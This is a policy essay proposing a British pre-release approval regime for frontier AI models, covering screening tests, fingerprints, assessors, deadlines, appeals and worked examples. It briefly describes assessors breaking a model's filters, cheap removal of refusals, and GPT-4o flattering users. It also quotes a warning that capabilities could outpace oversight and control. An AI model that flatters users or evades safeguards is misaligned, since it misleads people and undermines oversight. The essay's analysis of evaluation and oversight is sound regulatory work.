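A workable bill could have the regulator list developers that had already built a highly capable model and require them to run a short set of screening tests on each new model. Only a model that crossed a danger threshold in those tests would need a full assessment. Developers would not have to test a model fully just to learn whether the law applied, but a new developer could escape the rule until the regulator noticed it.

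### When an update becomes a new model

Developers choose their own version numbers, so a law cannot rely on them. A threshold based on the computing power spent on an update would also miss some changes that make a model more dangerous. European Commission guidelines use such a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Those companies generally take on a developer's duties if they use more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A developer can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to the internet or switching off a filter.

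The better trigger for a new assessment is a change in what the model can do or in how well its safeguards work. The developer would repeat the screening tests after each update, and would need a new assessment if the scores for dangerous capabilities rose clearly or if the developer had weakened a safeguard.

The law must also stop a developer from submitting one version and selling another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute calls a "bait-and-switch". Assessors can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the version they tested, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if a single digit in them changes. Anyone can check the fingerprint of an open-weight model. For a hosted model, inspectors would have to check the developer's servers, or send the public version the same prompts and compare the answers. Comparing answers is cheaper but would miss subtle changes. The fingerprint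 should also cover the filters and settings, because a developer can weaken those without changing the model.

### The evidence and the assessors

The developer should submit its evidence when it asks to release the model, early enough for someone to check it. The submission would contain the results of capability, safeguard and behaviour tests, including any safeguards that failed, and the developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It should also describe how hard the testers tried, because a low score after an afternoon of testing is weak evidence.

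In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted access to training data, which can show whether a model was trained on dangerous material. It wanted information about energy, water and working conditions too. Parliament may have good reasons to collect this information, but it would not help an official decide whether a model could attack a water company, and collecting it could delay the file.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help private firms become trusted assessors, and that the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that certifies testing laboratories, could approve those that meet the requirements. This would add capacity, but a firm that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The regulator should therefore choose the assessor and collect the fee from the developer. Government staff would still have to run tests that use classified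 knowledge.

Outside testers also create a security problem. RUSI (2026) examines how attackers could exploit the access that developers give evaluators, and includes a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. Louise Marie Hurel, one of the report's writers, warns that these risks "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" (quoted in Compare the Cloud, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*). A bill could require assessors to work on the developer's own computers, so that the regulator never holds a copy of the weights. It should make leaking a crime, exempt working attacks from freedom of information requests and forbid officials to use the evidence for spying.

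### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI's plan would put testing and enforcement in one body. The Commons committee noted that AISI is not a regulator, and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation its work depends on. That is a reason to keep the two roles separate, because a company is less likely to volunteer an embarrassing result to a body that can fine it.

oliritchie favours two bodies, with strict limits on what they share, and notes that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to regulators such as Ofcom. The same essay warns against relying on goodwill, because a company that learns of a new risk from AISI might later face a negligence claim for ignoring it. That gives the company a reason to stop asking.

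A strict barrier between AISI and the regulator could keep warnings about dangerous models from reaching the regulator. Suppose an engineer tells an AISI researcher in confidence that a model's filters have stopped working. If the researcher has to keep quiet, the regulator may clear a model that others in government know is dangerous. But engineers will stop talking to researchers who have to report everything. A bill could protect ordinary conversations, make an exception for serious and immediate danger, and require the results of formal tests to be sent to the regulator in every case.

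The main objection to having two bodies is that they would compete for the same scarce technical staff. AISI has little more than a hundred. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them as the institute takes on new work. If a new regulator recruited 40 testers, many would probably come from AISI.

The regulator could instead employ lawyers and a few senior scientists, and commission the tests from AISI or accredited firms. This would require fewer staff but weaken the separation, since companies would soon learn that an AISI test could block a launch. It still seems better than a merger, because AISI could keep its research staff apart from those doing formal tests, and the people who designed a test would not also rule on whether it was good enough.

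### Deadlines and silence

Twenty working days is a reasonable starting point, because the EU's code already treats that as appropriate for most evaluations. The period should start only when the assessors have a working model, because a configuration fault like the one in AISI's GPT-5.5 test could otherwise use up the time.

If officials miss the deadline, the law has to treat their silence as either consent or refusal. American drug law uses both. A company can begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the regulator agrees. An understaffed authority would let dangerous models through if silence meant consent, and would block safe ones, perhaps for months and without having to give a reason, if it meant refusal.

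How often this happens depends on staffing. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months, a rate of 24 a year. If each assessment took 20 working days, out of roughly 250 in a year, an average of 1.9 would be under way at once. If launches came at random, three teams would have more work than they could handle on about one day in eight. If screening cut the full assessments to eight a year, two teams would be enough about 97% of the time. Real launches tend to cluster as companies respond to each other, so the regulator would need some spare capacity.

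A workable rule would also need funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run and suggested a levy on industry. At the earlier example figure of £5 million each, 24 full assessments would cost £120 million and eight would cost £40 million.

### Grounds for refusal, and appeals

The standard in a bill should be whether a model, even with its safeguards, would make a listed catastrophe materially more likely than it already is with the tools people have. The bill should not require a model to be "safe", because tests cannot prove that. Ministers would propose the list and the thresholds, and Parliament would vote on them.

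If the regulator compared each model only with the one before it, the danger could build up. If it accepted ten models in a row, each 10% more dangerous than its predecessor, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first. The law should therefore also set a fixed limit.

Officials need to know what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. For a hosted model, the rule could require the regulator to show that the danger is probably real, since the regulator can still order the developer to withdraw the model later. For open weights, the developer should have to show that the danger is acceptably low. In both cases, the regulator should be able to refuse release solely because the developer withheld evidence or access.

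A full appeal against a refusal, in which judges reconsider the science, could last longer than the model's commercial life. A bill could instead have different officials review the decision within ten working days. After that, a tribunal could decide whether the regulator had acted lawfully and rationally, with closed hearings for secret evidence. The model would stay off the British market in the meantime unless the tribunal ordered otherwise. Some developers would lose money on refusals that turned out to be wrong.

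### Internal use

A rule that applies only at release does not cover the months when a company uses a model internally beforehand, and the reasons to worry about that use have grown. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham read from a letter in which AISI reported evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. AISI believed, with great uncertainty, that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

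Britain cannot control how a company uses a model in California, but it can require the company to report on that use before it sells the model in Britain. The report would cover who had used the model, what it had permission to do and any serious incidents. It would show assessors how the model behaves in real work, but would arrive too late to prevent an accident during development. For laboratories in Britain, Parliament could go further and require an assessment before wide internal use.

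### One draft rule

These choices could produce the following rule:

1. Listed developers must screen every general-purpose model, and every update to one, before releasing it in Britain.
2. A model needs a full assessment if it crosses a danger line, if it scores clearly higher than the developer's last fully assessed model, or if the developer has weakened its safeguards.
3. The developer must supply its evidence, a report on internal use and the access that assessors need. The regulator then has 20 working days, and can pause the clock once, for up to ten days, while the developer makes repairs.
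4. The regulator may refuse a release, or attach conditions, on the grounds described above. If it misses the deadline, the developer may release a hosted model.
5. Nobody may publish the weights of a model above a danger line without the regulator's explicit consent. British companies may not offer services based on weights published without it.
6. Organisations that run essential services may use a hosted model under supervision during the wait.
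7. The regulator can order a developer to withdraw a hosted model if new evidence shows that it meets the grounds for refusal.

For a hosted model, this combines a notice-and-wait duty with a power to refuse. For dangerous open weights, it is a full approval requirement.

### An American model sold through a paid interface

Heron, the imaginary model that can break into a simulated water company, comes from a listed American developer. It crosses the danger line for cyber attack in the screening tests, so the developer submits its evidence and gives the assessors a version that does not refuse requests. By day eight the assessors have reproduced the attack and broken the filters. The regulator pauses the clock for five days while the developer repairs the filters, and a new team then fails to break them. The regulator allows the release on condition that the developer reports serious misuse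 within 72 hours.

The process takes 25 working days, or five weeks. If the developer earns £500 million a year in Britain and loses a tenth of its revenue during the wait, the delay costs it just under £5 million, and the assessment costs another £5 million. At the earlier example's rate of £40 million per 30 days, British customers lose about £47 million in benefits. In return, Heron reaches them with filters that withstood a second attack, and water companies have had five weeks to use it on their own systems.

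The rule cannot keep Heron from criminals abroad if the developer launches in America on the first day. It could also fail if the US government told the developer not to give British assessors access. The regulator would then have to refuse the model, and British hospitals and banks would go without it. The rule could let ministers waive the assessment, but companies might lobby for a waiver every time.

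Developers must also be able to keep British customers out during the wait. The University of Surrey recounts that Anthropic turned off two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. A British law would need to give developers months to prepare and accept reasonable checks, such as a customer's location and billing address. The university also recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, which would help with the problem of Washington too.

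### A Chinese open-weight model

A Chinese company with no British business publishes the weights of a model called Lantern on an American website. Lantern is about as good at hacking as Heron. The company has never heard of the British regulator and has not asked for its consent.

By Monday, thousands of people have copies. The regulator can declare the release unlawful, but it is unlikely to collect a fine. It can stop cloud companies from running Lantern for customers in British data centres, and AISI can download the model, retrain it and warn water companies about what it can do. None of these steps prevents a criminal from running Lantern on a rented server in another country.

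British businesses that wanted a cheap model bear most of the cost. If 1,000 of them each pay £20,000 more for an alternative while they wait for the regulator, the rule costs them £20 million and prevents very little misuse. Once the weights are public, the regulator should lift the ban on British services quickly unless those services would add a danger of their own.

The rule does more good if the company wants British customers, because that gives it a reason to submit Lantern before publication. Assessors would try to retrain the model for harm, as an attacker would. The company might have left dangerous biology out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and AISI found that doing so made an open model harder to retrain for misuse. If Lantern still proved too dangerous, the regulator could refuse consent for publication but allow a hosted version.

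Assessing closed models also helps to prepare for models like Lantern. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If that gap holds, hospitals and water companies can learn from a full assessment of Heron roughly what anyone will be able to download within the year. The British regulator could not have stopped Lantern, but it could have used Heron's results to warn those organisations months before.

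### A modest update

Six months after Heron's release, its developer prepares Heron 1.1, which writes better Welsh and makes fewer mistakes in spreadsheets. The filters and the model's permissions stay the same. The developer runs the screening tests overnight, finds no clear increase in danger, sends the regulator the results with a new fingerprint and releases the update the next morning. The checks take some computing time and a few hours of staff work.

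The rule works here only if the screening tests include enough attempts. Suppose Heron succeeds in half of its hacking attempts, and a rise of five percentage points triggers a full assessment. With 200 independent attempts on each version, an update that changed nothing would still trigger a full assessment by chance about one time in six. With 2,000 attempts on each, this would happen less than once in 1,000 such updates.

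A developer could also make ten improvements, each too small to trigger an assessment. If each raised Heron's success rate by three points, the rate would go from 50% to 80% without a full assessment. The draft therefore compares each update with the last version that the assessors examined fully, so the second improvement would trigger a new assessment by bringing the total gain to six points.

The screening would still miss faults it didn't test for. If Heron 1.1 began to flatter users and encourage their bad ideas, as GPT-4o did in 2025, it would pass the hacking and biology tests and go on sale the next morning.
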